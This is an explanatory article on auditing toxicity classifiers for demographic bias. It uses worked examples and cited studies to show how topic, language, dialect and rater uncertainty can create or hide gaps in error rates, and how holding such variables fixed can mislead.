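# Auditing a toxicity classifier for differences across demographic groups while holding topic or language fixed

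## What the audit compares, and how topic and language distort it

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for abuse, hate or rudeness. News sites, social platforms and researchers use the scores to decide which comments to hold back, hide, delete or count. An audit for demographic bias checks whether the classifier makes more mistakes on text by or about some groups of people than others. The obvious method, comparing each group's error rate, can mislead because groups also differ in what they discuss and which language they write in, and classifiers err more on some topics and in some languages. These differences can produce a gap in error rates even when the classifier treats two groups identically, or hide a gap when it treats them differently.

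### From score to flag to action

For most of the past decade, the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It opened in 2017 and will stay in service until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that will probably make someone leave a discussion.

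The service returns a score between 0 and 1, but it isn't safe to read 0.8 as an 80% chance that a comment is toxic, or as a measure of how nasty it is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, unlike a real comment section. The service also scores only the words, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so a friend's joke and a stranger's insult get the same score if the wording is the same.

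A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. Text that scores above the threshold is flagged, and the site's operator decides what happens to it. The Coral Project, which makes software for comment sections, offered a Perspective plugin that warned users and rejected any comment scoring above a set level, 0.8 by default. Other sites send flagged comments to a human moderator or let readers filter them out.

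The largest platforms often act on content without human review. The trade outlet Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content this way, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. These figures cover every kind of rule violation, including toxicity. The 97.6% is the share of removals that were correct, so it doesn't measure how much harmful material stayed up or show whose harmless posts made up the other 2.4%.

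The EU's Digital Services Act requires services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. But a single overall accuracy figure can be the same whether errors are spread evenly across languages or fall almost entirely on one. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary creators who upload nearly the same mildly profane gaming rant, one in Vietnamese and one in English. The classifier flags the Vietnamese video and passes the English one. When Subasi and Chudziak tested a real TikTok video classifier on 790 clips, the gaps in error rates between language groups were too uncertain to count as findings, with only twelve harmless clips in the smallest group.

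### Author groups and target groups

A classifier can make a false positive, flagging a harmless text, which first harms whoever wrote it, or a false negative, letting a toxic text through, which harms whoever the text attacks. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call these over-moderation and under-moderation. Their audit of five commercial moderation services found both errors for some communities. The services missed implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people in particular, and also flagged too much harmless content related to them.

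Before computing anything, an auditor has to decide what "group" means. The author group is the demographic group of the person who wrote the text, and the target group is the group that the text mentions or attacks. A comment can have both, and they can differ. If a Muslim man writes about women, for example, his comment's author group could be Muslims or men, while its target group is women.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared groups of authors. Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race, so the researchers used dialect as a proxy, judging from a tweet's vocabulary whether it resembled African American English (AAE), which many, though not all, African Americans use. They trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 labelled tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive,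 compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, studied target groups by running four large language models on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short English test statements about groups including women, Muslims, immigrants and Black people. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Because the statements are test items, this result does not involve the race of any author.

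Both findings can be summarised as bias against Black people, which leads audits to confuse them. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) give one reason for the confusion in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, which is that a classifier that penalises AAE may discriminate against the same people much of the abuse is aimed at. Although the communities overlap, the measurements are separate, and each of the four possible error rates describes a different harm.

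| | Harmless text flagged | Toxic text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Author group | Members' innocent posts disappear | Members' abusive posts stay up |
| Target group | Innocent talk about the group disappears, whoever wrote it | Abuse aimed at the group stays up |

An auditor who wants to know whether Black users lose more innocent posts needs the comparison in the top left cell, which requires knowing or estimating each author's race. Public data more often supports the bottom row, because readers can label whom a comment mentions without knowing anything about its author. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 450,000 comments labeled this way in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. A result from the bottom row does not establish the corresponding result in the top row. Identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" can raise a score by themselves,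 and that may hurt gay or Muslim authors most if they use the words most, but showing this takes separate evidence.

### The rates, and two standards of equality

Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 comments are toxic and 900 are not, and the classifier flags 80 of the toxic comments and 45 of the non-toxic ones. We can calculate four rates from these counts.

- The flag rate is the share of all texts that the classifier flags: 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%.
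- The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- The true positive rate is the share of toxic texts that it flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses, here 20%. It is always 100% minus the true positive rate.

Two standards of equality use these rates. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal flag rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal error rates across groups among texts with the same true label.

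A classifier can easily satisfy equal opportunity but fail statistical parity. If a second group's 1,000 comments include 300 toxic ones and the classifier makes errors at the same rates as before, it flags 240 toxic comments and 35 harmless ones. Its flag rate is then 27.5%, more than double the first group's. It satisfies equal opportunity exactly but misses statistical parity by 15 percentage points. Even a perfect classifier would fail statistical parity, because it would flag 10% of the first group's comments and 30% of the second's.

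This is one of two objections to statistical parity that Hardt, Price and Srebro raised in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* in 2016. The other is that a system can satisfy parity and still behave absurdly. In their example, a lender accepts qualified applicants from one group and the same proportion of applicants from another group, chosen at random. Similarly, a moderation site could delete one group's abusive posts and an equal share of the other group's posts, chosen at random.

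Audits still use statistical parity largely because comparing flag rates doesn't require judging which texts are really toxic. Sap and colleagues used it when they ran their classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey. The classifiers rated tweets by African American authors offensive 1.5 times as often as other tweets. To interpret that as bias, they had to assume that tweets in one dialect are, on average, no more toxic than tweets in another. They stated this assumption and added that testing it would take a deep understanding of how different communities use profanity. An auditor who reports flag rates makes a similar assumption, even if the write-up doesn't state it.

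"Equal opportunity" can refer to two different calculations. Hardt and colleagues defined it for the people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In lending, the good outcome is a positive decision, so the rate to equalise is the true positive rate. In moderation, a positive decision gets a comment deleted. The people who deserve the good outcome are those who post harmless comments, so the rate to equalise is the false positive rate. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the term this way. Others keep the original formula and compare true positive rates on toxic texts, which suits a question about protecting the people those texts target. Equalized odds, a stricter standard from Hardt and colleagues, requires both rates to be equal across groups. Reporting only that a classifier "satisfies equal opportunity"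 therefore leaves unclear which rate was compared.

All of these rates also depend on the threshold. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the open model toxic-bert scores AAE text 1.8 times as high, on average, as Standard American English. If hardly any harmless text in either dialect reaches the threshold, the two false positive rates will still be close; with a lower threshold they may be far apart. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can change results drastically, and they propose measures that use the whole range of scores instead. For an audit of a deployed system, the threshold that matters is the one in use, because it determines which comments are removed.

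### How topic creates a gap

Suppose two author groups each write 1,000 non-toxic comments, some everyday chat and some about a contested topic such as immigration. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of the everyday comments and 12% of those on the contested topic, regardless of which group wrote them.

| Non-toxic comments | Group A wrote | Wrongly flagged | Group B wrote | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
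| Everyday | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Contested topic | 200 | 24 (12%) | 700 | 84 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 1,000 | 90 (9.0%) |

Group B's overall false positive rate is more than twice group A's, but within each topic the two groups have the same rate. The overall rates in the bottom row differ only because group B writes more about the topic where the classifier has a higher false positive rate.

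Topic is the covariate here, meaning a property of the text other than group that may affect the classifier's errors. The texts on one topic form a stratum. The five-point difference in the bottom row is the raw gap. A stratified gap is the average of the differences within strata, calculated with stated weights. In this example it is zero whatever the weights, because the difference is zero in every stratum. The composition effect is the part of a raw gap that arises because the groups' texts are spread differently over the strata, and here it accounts for all five points.

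Statisticians call topic a confounder when the groups differ in their mix of topics and the classifier's error rate differs between topics. Topic distorts the comparison only if both conditions hold. With two topics and no difference in how the classifier treats the groups, the distortion equals the product of the two differences. The contested topic makes up 70% of group B's comments and 20% of group A's, a difference of 50 percentage points, and the classifier's error rate is 10 points higher on that topic, so the groups' overall error rates differ by 5 points. An auditor can use this calculation to check quickly whether topic could plausibly explain a gap. If the groups' shares of a topic differ by only 5 points, and the error rates on that topic and the rest differ by 10, then topic mix accounts for half a point, and the rest of a 5-point raw gap must have another source.

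The distinction affects how to fix the classifier. An engineer who saw only the bottom row might look for a cause in how group B writes, where there is none. Reducing errors on the contested topic would help, and group B would benefit most. Members of group B still lose 9% of their innocent comments, and whether an audit should hold topic fixed depends partly on how much weight that burden deserves.

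Composition effects also occur in real audits. Beutel and colleagues examined a production classifier at Google that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy, with some action taken against the item if it does. The raw false positive rate was 5.3 times that of everyone else for one group of users and 2.18 times for another. But the groups also used the product for different things and addressed different audiences, and human raters judged more of their acceptable items to be borderline. The difference in borderline items explained only part of the gap.

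The 10.4% that Wang and Song found for statements about Black people is an even clearer example, though here the distortion comes from the type of sentence rather than the topic. HateCheck does not contain the same sentences for every group. Some groups also get statements with reclaimed slurs, words that members use among themselves without hostility, and classifiers are known to handle these badly. Of the model's 13 false positives on statements about Black people, 8 were on reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song then compared the groups using only the templates that appear word for word for all seven. On these, the model's error rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average of the other groups, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. In the raw figures, it was at least 6.8 points above that of every other group. A good part of the apparent bias therefore came from which sentences the suite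 contained, although perhaps not all of it.

Gaps do not always disappear when topic or language is held fixed. In the same study, another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, so composition cannot explain the gap.

### How topic hides a gap

Pooled figures can also hide a real difference between groups. This case gets less attention, probably because the pooled figures show no sign of a problem. Suppose group A stays the same, but the classifier has slightly higher false positive rates for group B on every topic, at 3% and 13%, and group B writes mostly everyday comments.

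| Non-toxic comments | Group A wrote | Wrongly flagged | Group B wrote | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 800 | 16 (2%) | 900 | 27 (3%) |
| Contested topic | 200 | 24 (12%) | 100 | 13 (13%) |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |

Every member of group B faces a higher risk of a false positive than a member of group A writing about the same topic. On everyday comments, the risk is 50% higher. But the raw gap in false positive rates is zero, so an auditor who checked only that gap would pass the classifier.

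The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the two effects now have opposite signs. Group B's share of contested comments is 10 points lower than group A's, and the classifier's error rate is 10 points higher on those comments, so the difference in topics lowers group B's overall error rate by one point. The classifier's worse treatment of group B raises it by one point, which cancels the reduction.

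In the table above, the difference in topic mix exactly cancels the effect of the classifier's worse treatment of group B. If the share of everyday comments in group B rises to 95%, its overall rate falls to 3.5%, below group A's 4.0%, even though the classifier still treats group B worse on both topics. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every stratum reverses in the total. It happens because a group's overall rate is an average of its rates by topic, weighted by the group's own mix of topics, so comparing two overall rates compares averages with different weights.

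A raw gap of zero is therefore no more trustworthy than a raw gap of five points. A hidden gap seems more dangerous in practice than a spurious one, because a spurious gap leads somebody to investigate, while people usually stop investigating when the pooled rates are equal.

### The same problem with language

Language can distort the comparison in the same way as topic. If a classifier performs worse in one language and one group writes more in that language, the pooled rates will differ even when the classifier treats both groups alike within each language. For example, *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective consistently gave German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, whatever the content. Any pooled comparison between a mostly German-speaking group and another group would partly reflect that difference.

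The distortion can be very large for missed abuse. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds systems of this kind. One of the five systems, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, missed 8.6% of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults) in English and 77.1% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

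In a hypothetical audit of target groups using those two rates, 90% of the implicit hate against one group is in English and the rest is in romanised Hindi, while for a second group the split is even. If the system works equally well for both groups within each language, it still misses about 15% of the hate against the first group and about 43% of the hate against the second. Language accounts for the entire raw gap of about 27 points.

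The same test shows why an audit should measure more than one kind of error. On harmless statements that resemble hate, the system wrongly flagged 26.2% in English and 19.9% in romanised Hindi. An auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that the system treats Hindi speakers better, and would miss that it lets through three-quarters of the implicit hate in their language.

### The question in its exact form

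In *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) give the example of testing whether a toxicity model performs differently on toxic comments directed at different demographic groups, comparing groups only within the same topic or language. The example concerns abuse that the model misses, grouped by target, but the same formulation works for comments it wrongly flags, grouped by author.

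They turn the question into two quantities. Write y = 1 when the classifier flags a comment, v = 1 when the comment belongs to the chosen topic or language, and ℓ = 0 or 1 for the two groups. The gap in conditional statistical parity is

P(y = 1 | v = 1, ℓ = 0) − P(y = 1 | v = 1, ℓ = 1),

which is the difference in flag rates between the groups, counting only comments in that one stratum. For conditional equal opportunity, add the true label y\*, with y\* = 1 for a toxic comment:

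P(y = 1 | y\* = 1, v = 1, ℓ = 0) − P(y = 1 | y\* = 1, v = 1, ℓ = 1).

That is a difference in true positive rates. Setting y\* = 0 on both sides gives the difference in false positive rates, which is the one that matters to people who write harmless comments. In the first worked example above, this difference is zero within each topic, although the raw gap is five points. In the second, it is one point within each topic, although the raw gap is zero.

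Conditional equal opportunity usually suits moderation better than conditional statistical parity. Two groups' comments on the same topic can differ in toxicity, so a difference in their flag rates can come from the comments rather than the classifier. Prost and colleagues mainly use conditional statistical parity, but only to keep the notation short, and they urge practitioners to consider which metric fits their application.

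To apply these definitions, auditors need to know each comment's group, its topic or language, and the classifier's decision. For conditional equal opportunity, they also need a trustworthy toxicity label. Prost and colleagues observe that auditors rarely have all of these for the same comments.

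## Choosing what to hold fixed

In the formulas for the conditional gaps, v is the variable the auditor holds fixed. It is usually topic or language, but it can also be dialect, keyword, or how unsure human raters were about a comment. The gaps don't count differences in error between values of v. If groups are compared within topics, for instance, a classifier can make six times as many mistakes on one topic as on another without affecting the result. Beutel and colleagues looked at earlier fairness measures that hold a variable fixed and found no general account of when to do so.

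### Confounders, mediators and resolving variables

Suppose an auditor collects group A's comments in a quiet month and group B's during an election campaign. The classifier makes more mistakes on election talk, so group B's error rate is higher. The collection date is a confounder in the strict sense, because it happens to differ between the groups and affects the errors but is not a consequence of group membership, so the auditor should hold it fixed.

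Suppose that members of group B write more about immigration because many of them are immigrants. Topic is then a mediator, a route by which group affects the outcome. Holding topic fixed excludes part of the effect of belonging to group B on a person's chance of having a harmless comment removed. Whether an auditor should exclude that part depends on whether the route is fair. The error tables can't settle this, because they can be identical whether the route is fair or unfair.

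*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "resolving variable" for a mediator that an auditor may hold fixed because group influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, these figures show no discrimination against women. But someone who thinks that earlier discouragement steered women away from certain departments won't accept it as resolving, and will still want an explanation for the overall gap.

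Formally, a prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from group to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two views of the paths from group to prediction. A sceptic treats every path as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. From the "benevolent viewpoint", every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy for the group, such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home. A sceptical auditor therefore has to justify each variable they hold fixed, whereas a benevolent auditor has to show that a path runs through a proxy before objecting to it, and will probably report fewer problems.

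They also prove that data alone cannot determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even after the auditor has named the resolving variables. Two different causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution of group, features and true labels, yet the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them. Collecting more comments doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the auditor knows the full distribution.

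### Controlling for too much

Auditors who worry about confounders often control for everything they have recorded. This risks included-variable bias, the bias from controlling for something that should have been left out. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The employer in that case required a high-school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with job performance.

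In their simplified version, the company promotes only employees with a diploma, and their chance of promotion rises with experience. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and both groups are equally experienced. If the company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group, it promotes 35% of its white employees and 15% of its Black employees. With only experience held fixed, the gap is 20 points, which is the harm the Court objected to. The gap falls to zero when diploma status is also held fixed, so an analyst who controls for both correctly models how the company makes decisions but misses the discrimination.

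The effect can be large in realistic data too. An earlier paper on the method, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), examined 2.2 million police stops in New York. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians, and about 1.2 times after controlling for everything recorded before the frisk. To find out which figure to trust, the researchers built a synthetic version of the data in which race played no direct part in the decision, but frisks corresponded poorly to the risk that someone carried a weapon. At equal risk, the true disparity in the synthetic data was a factor of 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, but the regression with every control showed almost no disparity.

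Their remedy is to estimate risk from all the covariates, then compare groups at equal risk without holding anything else fixed. In moderation, risk corresponds to the probability that a comment actually breaks the policy. True toxicity is therefore the easiest control to defend, and conditional equal opportunity already holds it fixed, but it is hard to measure. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, list content moderation among the fields where true labels are hard to obtain and developers train on past human judgments instead.

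### Topic and language

An audit that holds topic fixed allows the classifier's error rate to differ between topics. In the earlier example, group B wrote mostly about a contested topic and lost harmless comments at more than twice group A's rate, yet the stratified gap was zero. Beutel and colleagues likewise noted that if groups prefer different uses of a product, a measure that compares them within each use may fail to support those preferences.

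Holding topic fixed is easier to justify if the topic is inherently hard to classify than if the developers neglected it. Some topics that classifiers handle badly are closely tied to particular groups. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) studied the classifier that Twitter used to keep abusive tweets from being recommended to people who didn't follow the author. They trained a simple model to predict which tweets the classifier had wrongly flagged, then read through the 350 words that mattered most to its predictions. These included "gay" and "Muslim", place names such as Palestine and Ethiopia, and "racist", a word people often use to object to prejudice. An auditor who held "Ethiopia" fixed as a topic would compare Ethiopian authors with the few other people writing about Ethiopia, and could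 find that the classifier served both groups equally badly.

The problem is often worse with language, because a language can be spoken almost entirely by one group. In the earlier example of implicit hate in English and romanised Hindi, holding language fixed reduced a gap of about 27 points to zero, but that zero does not measure whether the system protects Hindi speakers as well as English speakers. Sabadin and colleagues treat each language community as a group and report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a main result.

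Language is a reasonable control when the groups use the same languages. An auditor comparing posts by women and men who write in both Hindi and English should hold language fixed. Otherwise, a small difference in how often each group uses Hindi could be mistaken for a difference in how the classifier treats women.

### Dialect and profanity

The argument for holding dialect fixed is that it separates the effect of dialect from the effect of race. If the classifier flags harmless posts at the same rate for Black and white authors who write in the same dialect, the problem is how it handles that dialect, and its developers know what training data to collect. This works only if the auditor knows authors' race from a source other than dialect. Most audits of AAE use dialect as the proxy for race, so holding it fixed leaves them no groups to compare.

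Dialect is a weak excuse for a racial gap, though, because a gap that arises through dialect is still a racial gap, with dialect as the mediator. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out that AAE often signals a cultural identity, so a classifier that penalises it suppresses Black authors' speech more than other people's. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, criticises work that treats AAE as just "another challenging domain" without considering who speaks it.

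It is harder to decide whether to hold profanity fixed. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which features of AAE trigger classifiers. They trained two classifiers on different public Twitter datasets and ran both on 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "ass" with "butt".

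| AAE tweets | Rated offensive (classifier 1) | Rated abusive (classifier 2) | Rated hate speech (classifier 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| With swear words, original | 96.2% | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| With swear words, reworded | 64.1% | 51.0% | 5.5% |

Grammar made little difference. The researchers searched for tweets with four types of AAE grammar, including "finna" (about to), the habitual "be" of "he be working out", and double negatives. For each type, Classifier 1 rated 25% to 29% of the tweets as offensive, about the same as for the whole set.

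This is decent evidence that swear words matter more than those four grammatical features, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between AAE and standard English comes from swearing. Every tweet was AAE, so there was no standard English to compare with, and the grammar test couldn't detect an effect common to all AAE tweets. The rewording was also imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swearing experiment and also found that rewording reduced the flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the list of replacement words.

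Whether profanity is a fair control depends first on the site's rules. The dataset behind classifier 1 counts any text with profanity as offensive, whether or not it is harmful. By that definition, flagging 96% of the tweets with swear words is close to perfect. A site that openly bans swearing can reasonably ask an auditor to compare groups among comments with the same swear words, to check whether the site enforces the ban evenly.

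Most sites say they remove abuse, however, and for those sites an audit that holds offensive words fixed can miss bias. The same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting between friends, as with the n-word among Black speakers. AAE also uses "ass" to add emphasis, as in "dry ass", which linguists class as grammar, so some of the words that Harris and colleagues replaced were features of the dialect. In test results that Sabadin and colleagues cite, four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. An audit that held the slur fixed would not count those errors as bias, even though they fall mainly on the people who reclaimed it.

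Some of the dialect gap remains even with extensive controls. Davidson and colleagues found that holding a keyword fixed usually shrank the gap without removing it. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) controlled for grammar, word categories and overall meaning in tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the six models tested were still biased against AAE in most settings.

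### Rater uncertainty

An auditor can also compare comments that human raters found equally borderline, as Beutel and colleagues did at Google. This excuses mistakes on comments that people also find hard to judge, which seems fair if the raters understand every group equally well, but they may not. Sap and colleagues traced part of the bias against AAE to annotators who were insensitive to differences in dialect. They also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

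If raters misread harmless jokes in AAE and give them borderline scores, the jokes join a stratum with standard English comments that really are borderline. When the classifier flags both at the same rate, the stratified gap is zero, and the audit misses the classifier's error because the raters made the same one. Beutel and colleagues assumed that their raters were unbiased and acknowledged that this was hard to check.

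### Why finer strata always remove the gap

A classifier that reads only the text is guaranteed to pass an audit that holds as much fixed as the data allow, so this approach is less safe than it might seem.

A classifier that flags every comment containing "finna" and no others would be useless for detecting abuse. If 10% of group B's harmless comments and 0.5% of group A's contain the word, the raw gap in false positive rates is 9.5 points. Holding topic fixed would probably leave most of that gap. Splitting each topic by dialect would remove much of it, because the two groups use the word at more similar rates when writing in AAE. Splitting again by whether the comment contains "finna" would remove the rest, because the classifier would flag either all or none of the comments in each subset, whichever group wrote them.

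The general argument takes one line. Let f(x) = 1 if the classifier flags text x, and 0 if it doesn't. Within stratum v, the gap in flag rates is

Σₓ f(x) · [P(x | v, ℓ = 0) − P(x | v, ℓ = 1)].

The classifier isn't given the author's group, so f(x) is the same for both. Any gap comes from the bracket, which measures how much the two groups differ in what they write within the stratum. The gap may rise or fall as the strata get finer, but when each stratum contains only copies of a single text, both probabilities are 1 and the gap is zero. None of this depends on the accuracy of f. Restricting the sum to harmless comments gives the same result for false positive rates.

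*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly concludes that, for algorithms in general, conditional parity with every permissible trait held fixed amounts to "unawareness", which requires that the algorithm not use the group label. A text-only classifier meets this requirement because it isn't given the label. A system that also uses account data, such as how often other users have reported the author, can still fail this requirement.

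Auditors don't give each sentence its own stratum, but a topic model with hundreds of clusters is a step in that direction. It may hold dialect fixed along with topic, because it sorts texts by vocabulary, which also marks dialect. The dialect detector used in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* is itself a topic model, trained on 60 million tweets. An auditor who wants to fix only topic should read a sample from each cluster to check whether dialect still varies within it.

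### Which control explains which gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when a control accounts for a difference in a model's performance between groups. Their graphs involve the model's input X (here the text), the true label Y and the group A, and the model turns its input into a score R. A control V explains a gap if

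{R, Y} ⊥ A | V,

which means that among comments with the same V, the score and the label carry no information about group. Performance would then be equal if the groups had the same distribution of V, a condition they test by reweighting the data.

In half of the graphs, the text determines the label, as when raters apply a written policy to the words. In the other half, the label comes first, as when someone sets out to abuse a person and then picks the words. The right-hand column of the table applies to any classifier that takes only the text as input, regardless of how well it performs.

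| Graph | What differs between the groups | Example in moderation | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which texts they write, though a given text is equally likely to be toxic from either | One group writes more about immigration, and raters judge everyone's words alike | The text |
| Outcome shift | Whether the same text is toxic | Both groups use a slur equally often, but only outsiders use it as an insult | Neither text nor label |
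| Complex shift, text first | Both of the above | One group writes more about race and also reclaims slurs | Neither |
| Label shift | How much of the text is toxic, though toxic texts look alike, and so do harmless ones | One target group receives more abuse, in the same style | The true label |
| Presentation shift | What toxic and harmless texts look like | Both groups are equally abusive, but one writes in AAE | Neither |
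| Complex shift, label first | How much is toxic, and what it looks like | One target group receives more abuse, much of it in code words | Neither |

The moderation examples are illustrations. Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data and on California census records, where the models predicted whether people earned over $50,000 or had public health insurance. The simulation results were generally as expected. In the census data, holding the inputs fixed explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance, where it generally failed to explain them.

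The label-shift row matters most to an auditor because it describes the only graph in which a text-only classifier automatically has equal false positive and true positive rates for both groups. Treating unequal error rates as proof of a faulty classifier therefore assumes label shift, but the best-known complaint about toxicity classifiers, which concerns AAE, looks more like presentation shift. In the covariate-shift row, the control is the whole text. Topic is only a rough summary of the text, so a gap can remain within topics even when that row applies.

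The score can also serve as a control. It explains the gap in every graph if the model predicts as well as possible for each group separately. Except under covariate shift, the model usually needs group membership as an input to do this, and moderation classifiers generally don't have it.

Even the best possible classifier performs unequally in most of these situations. As an example of covariate shift, suppose comments are either plain or heated. Plain comments have a 1% chance of being toxic and heated ones a 60% chance, regardless of who writes them, and the text gives no further information about toxicity. The most accurate policy is to flag only the heated ones.

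| Per 1,000 comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heated comments, all flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless comments among them | 40 | 120 |
| All harmless comments | 931 | 813 |
| False positive rate | 4.3% | 14.8% |

Group B's false positive rate is more than three times group A's, and no other way of classifying the text would make fewer mistakes overall. The rates differ because more of group B's harmless comments are borderline. Jung and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust all comparisons of error rates. A site could still decide that losing 15% of a group's harmless comments is too much and raise its threshold, though it would then miss more abuse. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the goal is accurate prediction for each group, but they say this shouldn't be taken for granted.

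One weakness of their method, which they acknowledge, is that under covariate shift any text-only classifier passes the comparison that holds the text fixed, however badly it fits the data. The argument about finer strata applies here too. If the developers had little text from group B to train on and the classifier misclassifies it as a result, the controlled comparison doesn't separate those avoidable mistakes from the unavoidable ones in the table. One way to check is to train a second classifier with more of group B's text, or with group as an input. If group B's error rates fall without performance worsening elsewhere, some of the original gap was avoidable.

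An auditor also learns little from the comparison when the text reveals the writer's group, as when a minority writes in its own language. The groups then have hardly any texts in common. Pfohl and colleagues show that holding the inputs fixed then appears to explain the whole gap, whichever graph is correct.

All of this assumes that the labelled comments represent the ones on the site, and they often don't. Of the 514,658 tweets that Twitter used to train its abuse classifier, 128,068 came from a sample chosen because the classifier already scored them high or users seemed likely to report them. Such selection can badly distort an audit. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of group A's harmless comments and 4% of group B's, and the auditor has labels for every flagged comment but only a tenth of the rest. The measured rates would be 17% and 29%, widening the gap from 2 percentage points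 to 12.

An auditor who knows the sampling rates can correct for this by weighting. Correction is harder if selection depends on both toxicity and group, for example because users report one group's abuse more readily than another's. Pfohl and colleagues found that even the best possible model on the labelled data is then not guaranteed, in any of the graphs, to have equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for each group across the whole site.

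### A rule for deciding

For each variable that might be held fixed, the auditor should first ask whether belonging to the group could affect it. If it couldn't, as with the date of collection, the auditor should hold it fixed. If it could, the auditor should hold it fixed in the main result only if the site could openly defend letting it affect scores to the people affected, for instance because the site's published rules depend on it. Swearing might pass this test if the site bans it, but the use of AAE would not. Holding fixed a variable that fails the test can still help the auditor find where a gap comes from, but it shouldn't be used to make the reported gap smaller.

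The site under audit shouldn't choose alone what to hold fixed. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can use conditional statistical parity to game the system, and recommends asking domain experts or legal officers which attributes are legitimate. Critics can abuse the choice too. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) points out that searching every combination of attributes will make an unbiased system look biased somewhere by chance. The auditor should record each control and the reason for it before computing any gap.

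The write-up should always give the raw gap beside the stratified one, along with the rates in each stratum. For the earlier example, it would say: "Group B loses 9% of its harmless comments and group A loses 4%. Within each topic the rates are equal, at 2% for everyday comments and 12% for the contested topic, which group B writes about more." A reader who rejects topic as a control can still see how much group B loses.

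## Computing the gap within strata and combining the results

Once an auditor has chosen what to hold fixed, they compare the groups within each stratum and then average the differences. Averaging takes more thought, because the same error rates can yield a stratified gap of 2.0, 3.5 or 4.5 points depending on how much weight each topic gets.

### The two conditions

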